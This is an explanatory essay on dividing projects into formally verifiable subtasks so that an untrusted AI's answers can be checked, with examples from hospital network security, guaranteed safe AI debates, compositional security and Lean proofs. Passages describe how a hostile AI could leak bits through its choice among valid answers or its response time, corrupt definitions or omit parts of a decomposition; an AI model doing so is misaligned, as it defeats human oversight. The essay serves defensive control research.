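# Splitting valuable projects into certifiable subtasks, and what stays unverified

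## What does it mean to split a project into subtasks that can be checked?

Few of the projects that people most want to give to a capable AI system come with a test that shows the whole project has succeeded. No program can confirm that a drug will cure patients or that a network is secure. But parts of these projects can be checked. For example, a program can verify that a circuit adds correctly or that a set of firewall rules blocks a given kind of traffic, and the result holds no matter who designed the circuit or wrote the rules. Several researchers have therefore proposed a way to use AI systems that nobody has good reason to trust. They would divide a project into subtasks whose answers a machine can check, give the subtasks to the AI, and discard every answer that fails its check. The checks rely on formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to establish that a program or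 piece of hardware meets a precise description of what it must do.

The simplest version uses an oracle AI, a system that can only answer questions and cannot act on its own. Some danger remains because people act on the answers. If an engineer installs firewall rules that an oracle wrote, a flaw in the rules becomes a flaw in the network, whether it came from a mistake or from an aim the developers never intended. Asking the oracle to explain itself is a poor safeguard. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) discusses systems that may be able to model and exploit human psychology, so that people can no longer safely deal with them directly. Accepting only certified answers avoids this problem, because the result of the check does not depend on the system's motives.

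### Certificates and checkers

A certificate is evidence, delivered with an answer, that lets a checker confirm a stated claim without trusting whoever produced the answer. The checker is a procedure, usually a small program, that accepts or rejects the certificate. Suppose someone asks for two factors of 8,051 and gets back 83 and 97. The answer is its own certificate, because multiplying the two numbers confirms it regardless of who or what found them.

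Now suppose the question is whether 8,053 has any factors other than 1 and itself. It is prime, so there are no such factors to multiply as a check. One way to certify this is to list the remainders on dividing it by each of the 24 primes up to 89, because any number that isn't prime has a prime factor no larger than its square root. "No attack path exists in this network" is a claim of the same kind. A single working attack would refute it, but establishing it requires a proof that covers every case, which a month of failed attacks does not provide.

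Proofs suit this purpose because they are much harder to find than to check. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) point out in *Provably safe systems* that the number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with the length allowed, yet Metamath, a system for formal mathematics, has a checker of only 300 lines of code whose running time grows in proportion to the proof's length. They would let an AI write the program and the proof, but never the checker. Splitting a proof also shortens the search. Finding two proofs of length *n* means searching about 2ⁿ + 2ⁿ candidates, while finding one of length 2*n* means searching about 2²ⁿ. When *n* is 20, that is about two million candidates instead of a trillion. This saving depends on someone having already found the right halfway statement.

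The trusted base is the tools, code and hardware that must work correctly for a certificate to be reliable. A checker of a few hundred lines is easy to audit, and *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) observes that people then don't need to understand the system or its proof. The hardware is harder to audit, and the same paper notes that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting its physical properties.

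If many answers would pass the check, a system could also use its choice among them to send a message or set something up. Ammann suggests requiring a proof that the answer is unique as well as correct. The system can then only give that answer or decline, so it has at most one bit of influence. The factors of 8,051, listed in order of size, meet this requirement, but a set of firewall rules does not. If 1,023 different sets would satisfy the specification, the system has 1,024 options, including declining, and its choice can carry ten bits. For such cases, Ammann would accept an upper limit on the information in the choice. A commenter on the post added that the system's response time could also carry information.

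### A hospital network

Suppose a hospital wants its network secured. The network connects patient records, infusion pumps, staff workstations, a booking website and guest Wi-Fi. No checker can test for "secured", so someone writes a decomposition, which lists the subtasks, gives each one a specification (a precise statement of what that part must do) and describes the interfaces between them. Who writes it matters a good deal if the AI is a candidate. One subtask might be to ensure that every login to the records system needs a second factor, another that no workstation can delete the backups, and a third that the firewall rules allow no route from the guest network to the patient records.

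Existing tools can settle the third. A network verification tool reads the configuration files of the routers and firewalls and builds a mathematical model of where each device would send each possible packet of data. Trying the packets one by one is hopeless. If the guest network has 65,536 addresses and the records server has one, the source address, the two port numbers and the protocol field leave 2⁵⁶ combinations, and at a million a second the test would last more than two thousand years. The tool works on whole sets of packets instead. Take a single firewall with four rules, which it reads from the top, applying the first that matches:

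| Rule | From | To | Port | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clinical workstations | Records server | 443 | Allow |
| 2 | Guest network | Records server | Any | Drop |
| 3 | Anywhere | Anywhere | 443 | Allow |
| 4 | Anywhere | Anywhere | Any | Drop |

The check starts with the set of all packets from the guest network to the records server. Rule 1 concerns clinical workstations, so it removes nothing from the set. Rule 2 drops every packet in the set, leaving none for rule 3 to allow, so the property holds. If an administrator had put rule 3 above rule 2, the guest packets for port 443 would have got through, and the tool could have printed one as a counterexample.

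In a network with dozens of devices, the calculation has to cover every link. An untrusted AI could do this work and supply a certificate, which would give for each link a set of packets meant to include all the guest traffic that can ever travel there. The checker confirms, without doing any searching, that the first set contains everything guests can send, that any packet a device sends out in response to a packet in its incoming sets is already in the set for the outgoing link, and that the set for the link to the records server is empty. If all three hold, no guest packet can reach the server.

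The hospital then has a theorem about a model of its network. The conclusion applies to the real network only if the devices run the configuration that the tool analysed and the model includes every link. If a technician runs a spare cable from a guest access point to the clinical switch, the conclusion becomes false for the real network, even though the proof is still valid. If the model identifies guests by their source address, the conclusion also depends on a visitor's laptop being unable to forge a clinical address.

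The theorem also covers only packets, not intruders. Guests may use the booking website, and the website may look up records. Both permissions are legitimate, and neither lets packets travel from guests to the records. But an intruder who takes over the website's server can reach the records from there, even though the certificate is still valid.

### Requirements, specifications and the world

Software engineers had a vocabulary for this gap long before anyone proposed using AI to write firewall rules for hospitals. Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson gave it its standard form in "Four dark corners of requirements engineering" (1997). Zave writes that, when it comes to requirements, the environment "is the only thing". The University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a course page that takes its definitions from the paper, distinguishes statements about how the world is, with or without the new machine,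 from statements about how people would like the world to be because of the machine.

Three kinds of statement matter. The requirement, R, is what people want to be true in the world once the project is finished. The specification, S, describes what the machine must do. World assumptions, K, are claims about the environment that the argument needs in order to get from one to the other, and that the checker does not test. The project is in order when K and S together entail R:

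K, S ⊢ R

Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023), in *A reference model for requirements engineering*, teach this relation to software students as the Zave–Jackson Validation Formula.

*Deriving Specifications from Requirements* (Jackson and Zave, 1995) gives the example of a zoo that has bought a coin-operated turnstile and needs software to control it. The zoo's first requirement is that nobody enters without paying, so the number of entries *E* must never exceed the number of coins *C*. The software cannot detect entries, but it receives signals for coins and for pushes on the barrier, and it can lock and unlock the barrier. Meeting the requirement therefore depends on two facts about the turnstile. Pushes and entries alternate, starting with a push, so *E* can never exceed the number of pushes *P*, and nobody can push a locked barrier. If the software locks the barrier in time to keep *P*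 from exceeding *C*, then *E* ≤ *P* ≤ *C*, and the requirement is met.

The specification mentions only coins, pushes and lock signals, all of them at the machine's own connections. Jackson (1997) explains in *The meaning of requirements* that a specification is meant to tell the implementer enough to build the machine without knowing anything more about the environment. Limiting the specification to these connections also makes a subtask checkable, because everything that concerns the world is in K, which the checker never examines.

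Even the requirement, R, can fail to capture what the zoo wants. Jackson and Zave define an entry as an event in which a visitor pushes the barrier fully home, so someone who vaults the barrier has not "entered", and R is still satisfied while the zoo loses money. They also ask, half seriously, whether the zoo's real requirement might concern its profits, in which case the best advice could be to sell the land.

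In the hospital example, S is the property of the firewall rules, and K includes the assumptions about cables and configurations. The residue is everything that success depends on but no certificate covers, and the formula helps sort it.

| Part of the residue | What it covers in the hospital |
|---|---|
| Requirement | Whether "no outsider reads the records" is what the hospital needs, given that an attacker who encrypts the records unread can still stop treatment |
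| World assumptions | No unrecorded cable or wireless link; the firewalls run the analysed files; visitors cannot forge addresses |
| Composition argument, if unchecked | The reasoning that blocked routes, strong logins and protected backups together keep the whole network safe |
| Integration | The scripts that load the rules onto the devices, and the temporary exception that someone adds on the night of the changeover |
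| Trusted base | The checker, the program that translates the manufacturer's rule language into logic, and the firewall's own processor |

The composition argument is the reasoning that the whole project meets its specification if every subtask meets its own. Engineers can sometimes have a machine check this argument too, and a separate body of theory covers the conditions under which they can. Integration is the joining of finished parts into one working system, and it includes the connecting code, the wiring and the procedures people follow.

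Parts of the residue can fail together. Dalrymple and colleagues give the usual arithmetic for redundant safeguards: if two components each fail at most once in *n* times, and the failures are independent, both fail together at most once in *n*² times. Two barriers that each fail at most once in a thousand times would fail together at most once in a million. That figure doesn't hold if the hospital's firewall check and its backup check both start from the same out-of-date network diagram. The diagram is then a common cause, a single fault or mistaken belief that makes several supposedly independent parts fail together.

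### Guaranteed safe AI

The most ambitious version of the proposal would put as much of K and R as possible inside the proof. Tegmark and Omohundro argue that a sufficiently capable hostile AI will probably find whatever weakness exists, so tests that found none give little assurance. But no AI, however intelligent, can prove a falsehood or do what is provably impossible. They want powerful computers to run only code that comes with a proof that it meets agreed specifications, on hardware that physically cannot run anything else. They would put similar controls on DNA synthesisers, drones and chip factories. People would still write the specifications, with help from AI.

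In a comment on Ammann's post, Omohundro described the central component as a gatekeeper. The AI may do any computation, but it must supply a solution and a proof that the solution meets its specification, and the gatekeeper lets nothing through until the proof passes. He argued that people could have any problem solved by a system that takes formal problem statements and returns solutions with proofs, which, if true, would mean that using a certified oracle loses nothing of value.

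Tegmark and Omohundro base their claim that this is the *only* safe path on Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement that is true in all models has a proof. Because computers have finitely many states, they conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it. This reasoning is sound for a system that the axioms describe completely, but a proof about a hospital covers only the hospital as described, and the description still omits the spare cable. Their cybersecurity example has a similar weakness. They call it quite easy to specify that nobody can gain access to a computer without valid credentials, but an intruder who has tricked a nurse out of her password has valid credentials, so the specification would not rule out the intrusion.

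Dalrymple and colleagues, who include Tegmark and Omohundro, address the environment directly. Their "guaranteed safe AI" has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. A safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a certificate that the system, or a particular output from it, satisfies the specification relative to the world model. The safety specification is closer to Zave and Jackson's R than to their S, because it concerns outcomes in the world. The world model is K, written out so that a proof can use it. For the hospital, it would include the cabling, the staff and what an attacker can do.

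The guarantee can be a proved upper limit on the probability of harm rather than an absolute assurance, and the model can include a probability that it is wrong. If the world model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a property proved over *n* steps should hold in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If the chance that someone rewires the hospital network without recording it is one in a thousand per day, even a flawless proof supports only about 69 per cent confidence by the end of a year. Employees are too complicated to predict, so the model can leave their behaviour open, for instance by allowing a clerk to click on any link. The verifier must then show that the property holds whatever the clerk chooses.

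### The dispute over world models

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules from which to prove things. His main example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used a verification tool to show that bugs in the onboard software would not make it fail. They proved nothing about the landing, and they did not prove that the computer would keep working if a transistor was defective. Historically, about half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes roughly 20 per cent of the failure risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate from about 50 per cent to about 40.

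The problem is worse in biology. Dickson argues that proving a DNA sequence harmless would require simulating its effects on a whole human body for years, and in 2022 the leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one deliberately minimal cell. The simulation would also need data about the body's starting state, which nobody can collect. Even with a valid proof about a DNA synthesiser, a buyer still cannot tell whether the physical machine matches the one described in the proof. Dickson grants that AI will help to find proofs but doubts that it will help soon enough with models and specifications, so progress in automated theorem proving does not answer his objection.

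*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes a broader objection from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, that a safety proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physics next changes. Dalrymple and colleagues reasonably reply that present theories are accurate across the conditions that matter here, and that the specification can require the system to stay within those conditions. They also respond to the objection that the world is too complex to model at all. They argue that any strategy for safe AI rests on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. They add that an AI able to carry out elaborate harmful plans reliably would show that accurate models are possible. This last argument is insufficient because humans may be unable to audit a model that works inside a machine.

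Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 paper, published the fullest reply, which argues that a model can be true without being exact. A safety proof may only need a model to show that a temperature stays below 50 degrees, not to give its exact value. Such a model is called a sound overapproximation because it allows for everything that can happen and some things that cannot. It does not need complete data about the starting state. In the viral case, Ammann would replace the simulated body with a check of each viral protein against each protein on the surface of human cells, to see whether any pair could let the virus in. The test would wrongly reject some useful gene therapies, and Ammann concedes that it is beyond current capabilities. To catch errors in the model itself, monitors would compare the running system with the model's predictions and switch to a more cautious controller when the two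 diverge. Cryptographic authentication would tie a proof to a particular machine, provided that nobody has tampered with the hardware.

The reply also narrows the claim. Ammann recommends the approach for well-understood domains such as power grids, supply chains and software, but not for chatbots or problems that depend on what particular individuals do. Omohundro said in his comment that he and Tegmark had never proposed an automatic judge of which DNA is safe. A biosafety board would list the permitted sequences, he said, and the proof would cover only the machine's adherence to the list. That is far easier to prove, but it leaves the safety of the listed sequences outside the proof. It is also hard to reconcile with the 2023 paper, which described AI systems that would not synthesise designs "unless they were provably safe for humans", so Dickson had a basis in the paper for the claim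 he attacked.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop where the 2024 paper took shape and turned down co-authorship, was not persuaded. In a talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he favoured using AI to build verified software but denied that this could replace work on AI safety, and he said the biological modelling was wildly beyond the state of the art. In a comment on Ammann's post, he complained that advocates retreat to closed, well-understood domains when the question is feasibility and return to the dangers of advanced AI when the question is importance. He also doubted that anyone could find overapproximations that are both sound and useful. In the hospital example, a model in which any clinician's workstation may be hostile is cautious, but no network on which doctors can read their patients' records would pass. To get a usable network, the modeller has to make an assumption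 about the workstations that may be false.

Hatfield-Dodds called the programme vaporware and asked for a demonstration. Another commenter thought this was unfair because the paper was less than a year old and several funded projects that should test the programme were under way. Interest in formal verification has continued. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than twenty leaders and experts from industry, government and research ranked formal verification of security properties ninth in importance among areas of AI security work. The report discloses that one co-author runs a company whose products the recommendation could help. The ranking measures how much these people would value such proofs, not whether anyone can build a world model good enough to support them.

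## When do certified parts add up to a certified whole?

Suppose the hospital has certificates for its firewall rules, its logins and its backups. It still needs an argument that these parts together protect the network, which is hard to make because few parts work regardless of what the others do. The records server keeps patient data private only if the login service never authenticates an impostor, and the login service works only if the records server never leaks the keys they share. Each certificate therefore guarantees a property M of its part only as long as the part's surroundings satisfy an assumption E. Assume-guarantee reasoning combines these conditional guarantees into a conclusion about the whole system.

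The conditions are unavoidable because any component will misbehave in a sufficiently hostile environment, as Abadi and Lamport explain in *Conjoining Specifications* (1995). For example, a circuit that expects a 0 or a 1 on each input wire may give an output outside its intended range if a wire carries a voltage halfway between the two. The conditions also limit what a certificate guarantees. According to *A Logical View of Composition*, a system has no obligations when its environment operates incorrectly, so if one part violates its specification, neighbouring parts may no longer have to meet theirs.

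### Promises that depend on each other

The hospital's two promises are circular because each server relies on the other. Abadi and Lamport use two tiny programs to show when circular promises support a conclusion. Process C controls a variable *c* and process D controls a variable *d*. Both start at 0. C does nothing except repeatedly copy *d* into *c*, and D does nothing except repeatedly copy *c* into *d*.

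In the first example, C guarantees that *c* always equals 0, provided that *d* always equals 0, and D guarantees that *d* always equals 0, provided that *c* does. Both guarantees hold, and together they imply unconditionally that both variables stay at 0. We can show this without looking at the programs. If either variable ever changed, one process would have to change its variable first, while the other variable was still 0. That process would then have violated its guarantee while its assumption still held, which its certificate rules out.

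The reasoning fails if C instead guarantees that *c* eventually equals 1, provided that *d* eventually equals 1, and D again guarantees the reverse. The same two programs also meet these guarantees, because if a 1 ever appeared in one variable, the other process would copy it. But both variables stay at 0 forever, so two true conditional guarantees have led to the false conclusion that both variables eventually equal 1.

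The difference is that the first argument can proceed one time step at a time. Both variables start at 0. If both promises have held up to step *n*, each process must keep its own for at least one more step, so both hold at step *n* + 1, and by induction they hold forever. This induction doesn't work for liveness properties, which are promises that something good will eventually happen. Even after a billion steps at 0, neither process has broken its promise, because *c* might still become 1 at the next step. Abadi and Lamport call failures to keep such promises "sins of omission". They restrict the easy form of the argument to safety properties, which can fail only by being violated at a particular instant.

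The promise needs the words "at least one more step". In earlier work, Abadi and Lamport wrote it as a plain implication, "if E, then M", which allows a system to break its guarantee first as long as its environment breaks the assumption later. Suppose a faulty C sets *c* to 1 at step 5 and D copies it at step 6. Over the whole run, "*d* always equals 0" is false, so C's implication counts as true even though C caused the failure. Requiring M to hold for at least one step longer than E rules this out.

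The hospital's backups could fall into the liveness trap. Suppose each of two backup servers is guaranteed to finish tonight's copy eventually, provided that the other does. Both could wait forever without violating their guarantees. Replacing "eventually" with "by 6 a.m." turns each guarantee into a safety property, and the fault then shows up when someone tries to certify the parts. If both servers were still waiting at 6 a.m., they would violate their guarantees at the same moment, so no one can prove that either server keeps its guarantee a step longer than the other. The designer has to make one server start without waiting for the other.

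When the circular reasoning is sound, the method saves much work. Abadi and Lamport give the example of two processes that find the greatest common divisor of two numbers, *a* and *b*, by repeatedly subtracting the smaller from the larger. In the original design, the first process compares the numbers and subtracts in a single indivisible action. A more realistic version first copies *b* into a private variable, then subtracts the copy from *a*. This version is wrong on its own. If *a* is 10 and *b* is 6, and *b* drops to 4 just after the process copies it, *a* becomes 4 when it should become 6. The version is correct if *b* never changes while *a* is larger, and the second process guarantees this because it changes *b* only when *b* is larger. Verifying the first process therefore requires only that fact about the second, not its whole program.

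Even here, the obvious rule for combining the promises is unsound. If every assumption and every guarantee were a statement that can never be true, all the rule's premises would hold trivially, and it would "prove" that the system does the impossible. Abadi and Lamport's theorem has more complicated premises to prevent this. They report that splitting a proof in this way has let automatic procedures handle verifications that people previously had to guide entirely by hand. Lamport was less enthusiastic in *Composition: A Way to Make Proofs Harder*. But for an untrusted AI, the extra proof effort may be worthwhile. If the AI supplies a proof of the composition argument along with its proofs about the parts, a checker can verify that too, so the composition argument no longer stays unverified.

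### Secrecy can fail when parts are joined

Some properties can fail for the whole even when every part has been correctly proved to have them. The best-known case is noninterference, the requirement that nothing done by users with access to secrets should affect what other users see. McCullough (1988), in *Noninterference and the composability of security properties*, showed that two components can each meet this requirement while the system made by connecting them does not.

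A small example shows how this can happen. The hospital's records system holds a secret bit *h*, which is 1 if a certain politician is a patient. The pharmacy system sends the records system a random bit *x* over a private line, and the records system sends a random bit *y* in return. Each system then publishes one bit on a status page. The records system publishes 1 if *h* + *x* + *y* is odd and 0 otherwise, and the pharmacy system does the same for *x* + *y*. An outsider who sees only one of the published bits learns nothing about *h*, because *x* and *y* make that bit equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever *h* is. But anyone who sees both learns *h*, because the two bits agree when *h* is 0 and differ when *h* is 1.

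A lecture in UC Davis' *ECS 235B, Foundations of Computer and Information Security* (2026) describes a leak that involves no randomness, using three programs called Hughie, Louie and Dewey. Hughie reads a secret bit but has no output, so it cannot leak anything. Louie and Dewey have no input, so they have nothing to leak. Louie sends Hughie two messages through a buffer that holds only one, and then publishes a 0. Dewey does the same through a separate buffer, and then publishes a 1. Hughie takes a message from Louie's buffer if the secret bit is 0 and from Dewey's if it is 1. Only the program whose buffer now has room can send its second message and go on to publish, so the published bit equals the secret bit. The analysis of the parts treats sending a message as pure output, but in the joined system a sender that has to wait for space also receives information, so the secret leaks through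 the buffers that connect the programs.

The problem also arises with the version of noninterference that practical tools such as JSFlow, Jif and SPARK Examiner enforce. Rafnsson and Sabelfeld showed in *Compositional Information-flow Security for Interactive Systems* that two programs can each satisfy this version and yet form an insecure system when they run side by side.

Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, give a general account of what sets such properties apart. They describe a system as a set of traces, each a record of one possible run. "*c* always equals 0" is a trace property, because an inspector could check each run separately. Noninterference can't be checked this way, because whether a run is acceptable depends on whether the system could also have produced certain other runs. One version requires that, for any two runs, there is a third with the secret inputs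 of the first and everything the public saw in the second. Clarkson and Schneider call a property of a whole set of runs a hyperproperty. Another example is an average response time below one second over all runs, since no single slow run violates it.

This explains the leak at the hospital. On its own, the records system has a run for every combination of secret and published bit. Connecting it to the pharmacy leaves only the runs in which the two systems agree on *x* and *y*. None of these has *h* equal to 1 and two matching published bits, so an outsider who sees matching bits can rule out *h* = 1. Removing runs can never break a trace property, since whatever held in every run still holds in those that remain. But it can break a hyperproperty by removing the runs that prevented the outsider from ruling out a value of the secret. McLean (1994), in *A General Theory of Composition for Trace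 Sets*, concludes that Abadi and Lamport's principle for combining promises does not apply to security properties of this kind.

Runs can also disappear when a programmer turns a loose specification into a definite program. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that may output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, with nothing specifying which. The possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is, so the system satisfies a policy that its output be independent of the secret. A program that always outputs the secret complies with the specification but reveals the secret every time. An untrusted AI could deliver that program with a valid proof that every run complies. To prevent this, the specification has to state the secrecy requirement separately, and the checker has to test it on the finished program.

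Researchers have made secrecy carry over to the whole by restricting either the parts or the connections. McCullough (1990), in *A hookup theorem for multilevel security*, proposed a stronger property, restrictiveness, which a system has if all its parts have it. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved McCullough's conjecture that noninterference survives when parts are connected without feedback, meaning that no part's output returns to it through another part. Both leaks above depend on feedback. In one, the records and pharmacy systems send bits to each other, and in the other, a full buffer holds up its sender. McLean found that four related properties survive when one system feeds another in a chain, but only two survive feedback in general.

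Stronger properties also exclude useful systems. A UC Davis lecture discusses strong noninterference, which still holds when systems that have it are connected, but which forbids secret outputs that no secret input has caused. That rules out a system that only copies public data to users with higher clearance, although such a system cannot leak a secret. Whoever splits up a project therefore has to choose properties that will still hold once the parts are connected as planned, and a checker that sees one part at a time cannot tell whether they have done so.

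### How far certification can reduce the risk

Let *p₁* to *pₙ* be the chances that each of *n* parts fails to meet its specification, and let *r* be the chance that something in the residue defeats the project even if every part is correct. The residue may include a composition argument that nobody has checked, a false assumption about the world, or harm that someone assembles from harmless pieces. The project can fail only if a part fails or the residue does, so

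P(failure) ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ + r

This upper limit holds whether or not the failures are independent. With 50 parts that each have a 1 per cent chance of failing, and an *r* of 10 per cent, the limit is 60 per cent. If the failures are independent, the chance that everything works is exactly 0.99⁵⁰ × 0.9, or about 54 per cent, so the chance of failure is about 46 per cent. The table repeats the calculation for better-certified parts and for a residue half as large.

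| Chance that each of 50 parts fails | Chance of project failure, r = 10% | Chance of project failure, r = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 45.5% | 42.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 14.4% | 9.6% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10.4% | 5.5% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 10.0% | 5.0% |

The first round of certification, which makes each part ten times more reliable, reduces the risk by about 31 percentage points. The next tenfold improvement reduces it by only 4 points, and a further hundredfold improvement by less than half a point. No amount of work on the parts can bring the total risk below *r*. Once each part fails only one time in 10,000, halving the residue reduces the risk more than ten times as much as perfecting all 50 certificates.

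When the parts are uncertified, the priorities are reversed. Halving the residue then reduces the risk only from 45.5 to 42.5 per cent, so a team that starts with poor components is right to fix them first. The 10 per cent value for *r* is an assumption, and *r* is the hardest number to estimate in a real project because it covers what nobody has managed to specify.

Independence matters less here than for backup systems, where a shared fault can invalidate the calculated failure rate. All 50 parts have to work, so if their faults tend to occur together, the chance that at least one fails goes down. If they all fail together or not at all, the chance is 1 per cent, compared with about 39 per cent for independent parts.

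The residue also depends on how the project is divided. Fifty parts form 1,225 pairs, and the parts in any pair could interact in a way the specifications don't cover. Smaller parts are usually easier to certify, but dividing a project into more parts adds interfaces, which may increase *r*.

### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with an extreme number of parts and almost no residue. It used language models to solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks of different sizes from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for 20 disks takes 2²⁰ − 1 moves, or 1,048,575. In earlier tests, a single model had to write out the entire sequence, and the models' success rate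 fell to zero beyond five or six disks.

Meyerson and colleagues used a separate model call for each move. The prompt contained the previous move, the current position of the disks and a strategy. The strategy was to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move had not involved it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that leaves it where it is. The model returned its move and the resulting position, which went into the next call's prompt without the accumulated text of earlier calls.

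At each step, the system kept asking until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. If a single answer is correct with probability *p*, and wrong answers always take the same form, which is the worst case, a required lead of *k* votes produces the right answer with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

At an error rate of one in a thousand, about the rate observed for short replies, a system that took the first answer at each step would make about a thousand mistakes over the full puzzle. Requiring an answer to lead by two votes would give a 35 per cent chance of no mistakes, and requiring a lead of three would raise it to 99.9 per cent. The lead needed for a given reliability grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so the voting needed at each step stays manageable as the task gets longer.

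This low cost depends on small steps. If two models each write a hundred moves, their sequences will rarely match unless both get every move right, so votes on long answers seldom agree. Meyerson and colleagues calculate that the expected cost grows exponentially with the number of moves in each call.

The system also threw away replies that exceeded 750 tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes) or broke the required format. Long replies were much more likely to be wrong, typically because the model had become confused and kept repeating the same arguments. With these rules, the system made all 1,048,575 moves without an error. It used GPT-4.1 mini, a small, inexpensive model that does no extended reasoning before answering.

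The voting calculation assumes that errors are independent, but they were not quite independent. When Meyerson and colleagues left out the filtering, they found more steps with two wrong answers in the first two votes than chance would predict. One step, number 10,241, needed 18 votes. In the sample errors they print, the model read one peg's list of disks from the wrong end, mistook the bottom disk, 14, for the top one, and moved disk 13 onto it. The correct answer still won, but a majority vote does not certify an answer, because a mistake that the model makes nearly every time will also win. So would a particular wrong answer that a model gave on purpose. A program that tested each move against the strategy would have caught both problems, and for this puzzle it would take only a few lines.

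Meyerson and colleagues supplied the decomposition by putting the strategy in every prompt and defining a step in advance, because they wanted to measure models' ability to carry out a plan separately from their ability to devise one. They note that models most often suggest this same strategy when nobody provides one, but they leave the automatic discovery of good decompositions as an open question. The strategy also came with an argument that correct steps add up to a correct solution, since mathematicians already know that following it moves an even number of disks to the right peg. The puzzle also requires no assumptions about the world, because the position of the disks is just a list of numbers.

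In a smaller test, Meyerson and colleagues had the models decide how to split up the multiplication of two large numbers. The models proposed ways to divide the problem into two simpler ones and recombine the results, then voted on the proposals in separate calls, and the system repeated this on the pieces. With enough votes, it multiplied pairs of five-digit numbers perfectly and six-digit numbers with about 95 per cent accuracy. But people have known how to split up multiplication for centuries, and a calculator can check the result.

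## Why does large-scale formal mathematics come closest to full certification?

In mathematics, a computer can check every piece of a very large proof and also the reasoning that joins the pieces. Mathematicians do this with a proof assistant, which Buzzard's *What goes into Formalizing Fermat?* describes as a programming language expressive enough to handle theorems and proofs. The proof is the certificate, and the assistant's kernel checks each step of it against the axioms and the rules of logic. Most of the projects below used the proof assistant Lean, which Leonardo de Moura began in 2013 as a Microsoft project for proving code correct, according to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026).

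For a large proof, people usually draw up a blueprint, a graph of statements whose arrows show which statements depend on which. Anyone can prove one node while assuming the nodes beneath it. Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. A simple blueprint could place three nodes beneath it, covering the exponent 4, the odd primes up to 13, and the primes from 17 upwards. These cases are enough because every *n* above 2 is a multiple of 4 or of an odd prime, and a solution for any exponent gives a solution for each of its factors. A solution for exponent 15, for instance, gives one for exponent 5, since a¹⁵ = (a³)⁵.

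That last piece of reasoning is the composition argument. In Lean it is the proof of the top node, and the kernel checks it like any other proof. If the third node began at 19 instead of 17, the proof of the top node would fail.

### Earlier projects

Referees could not fully certify Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, so he turned to formal proof. The conjecture is that the way supermarkets stack oranges has the highest possible density (Bailey, 2026, *AI software completes a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem*). His project, Flyspeck, used older proof assistants and finished in 2014. In 2020, Peter Scholze asked for a formal check of one of his own theorems because he wanted to be surer of it. Volunteers completed the check, called the Liquid Tensor Experiment, in Lean in 2022.

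In 2023, Terence Tao and three colleagues proved the polynomial Freiman-Ruzsa conjecture, which concerns sets whose members produce unusually few different sums. Tao wanted to formalize the proof just to show that it could be done. Volunteers used a blueprint to divide the work and finished in about three weeks.

Fermat's Last Theorem was a much larger target. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995, after a reviewer found a gap in his 1993 version that took a year to repair. In 2024, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London began leading an effort to formalize a modern version of the proof. According to Lean's website, his project also uses a blueprint, so people can contribute without being experts in the whole argument.

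### Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days

In August 2026, a small team at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reached this goal first. Its initial attempts failed. Claude agents made some early progress but soon lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. The agents also duplicated work, according to DAPLab, a Columbia University laboratory. These attempts still supplied about 7 per cent of the final proof's non-boilerplate lines.

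The effort succeeded after the team switched to Prove2Me, a platform that Anthropic researcher Tianyi Peng built with colleagues at Columbia. Prove2Me maintains a shared graph of statements, which the agents used to decide what to prove next. It stores statements and proofs in separate files, so an agent can build on a statement that nobody has proved yet. Each statement also has a plain-language description, which helps agents find and reuse existing results.

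Dozens of agents then worked in parallel from 7 to 17 August. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, the finished proof contains 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines of code. People wrote the one-line statement of the goal and occasionally commented on priorities, but they wrote no other Lean and no mathematics. The agents wrote all the intermediate statements, and so produced almost the entire decomposition.

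Some of those statements were false. Other agents usually reviewed a statement before anyone worked on it, and they caught several errors. On the last day, one agent approved a lemma based on a general argument, and another then found a counterexample by calculating a specific case. That evening, an agent discovered that it had approved a different lemma by cancelling a multiplication where cancelling isn't allowed. Cancelling fails in the same way on a clock face, where doubling 1 o'clock and doubling 7 o'clock both give 2 o'clock.

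### Why the author of the plan did not have to be trusted

If a hostile agent had written the intermediate statements, it could have wasted effort but could not have made the final theorem appear proved. A false statement has no proof, so it and everything that depended on it would have stayed open. A true but useless statement would not have helped to prove the one above it.

A hostile agent might also tamper with a definition. The proof shows that any counterexample to Fermat's theorem would produce an unusual curve called a Frey curve. One branch of the graph proves that this curve must be "modular", meaning roughly that counting its points gives the same numbers as a certain highly symmetric function. Another branch proves that it cannot be modular. If an agent had defined "modular" so loosely that every curve qualified, the first branch would have become trivial, but the second would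 have had to prove that no Frey curve exists, which is as hard as proving Fermat's theorem.

The reviews therefore saved time, but correctness did not depend on them. The hospital has no similar protection, because every certificate could still pass if a hostile author left the booking website out of the hospital's decomposition.

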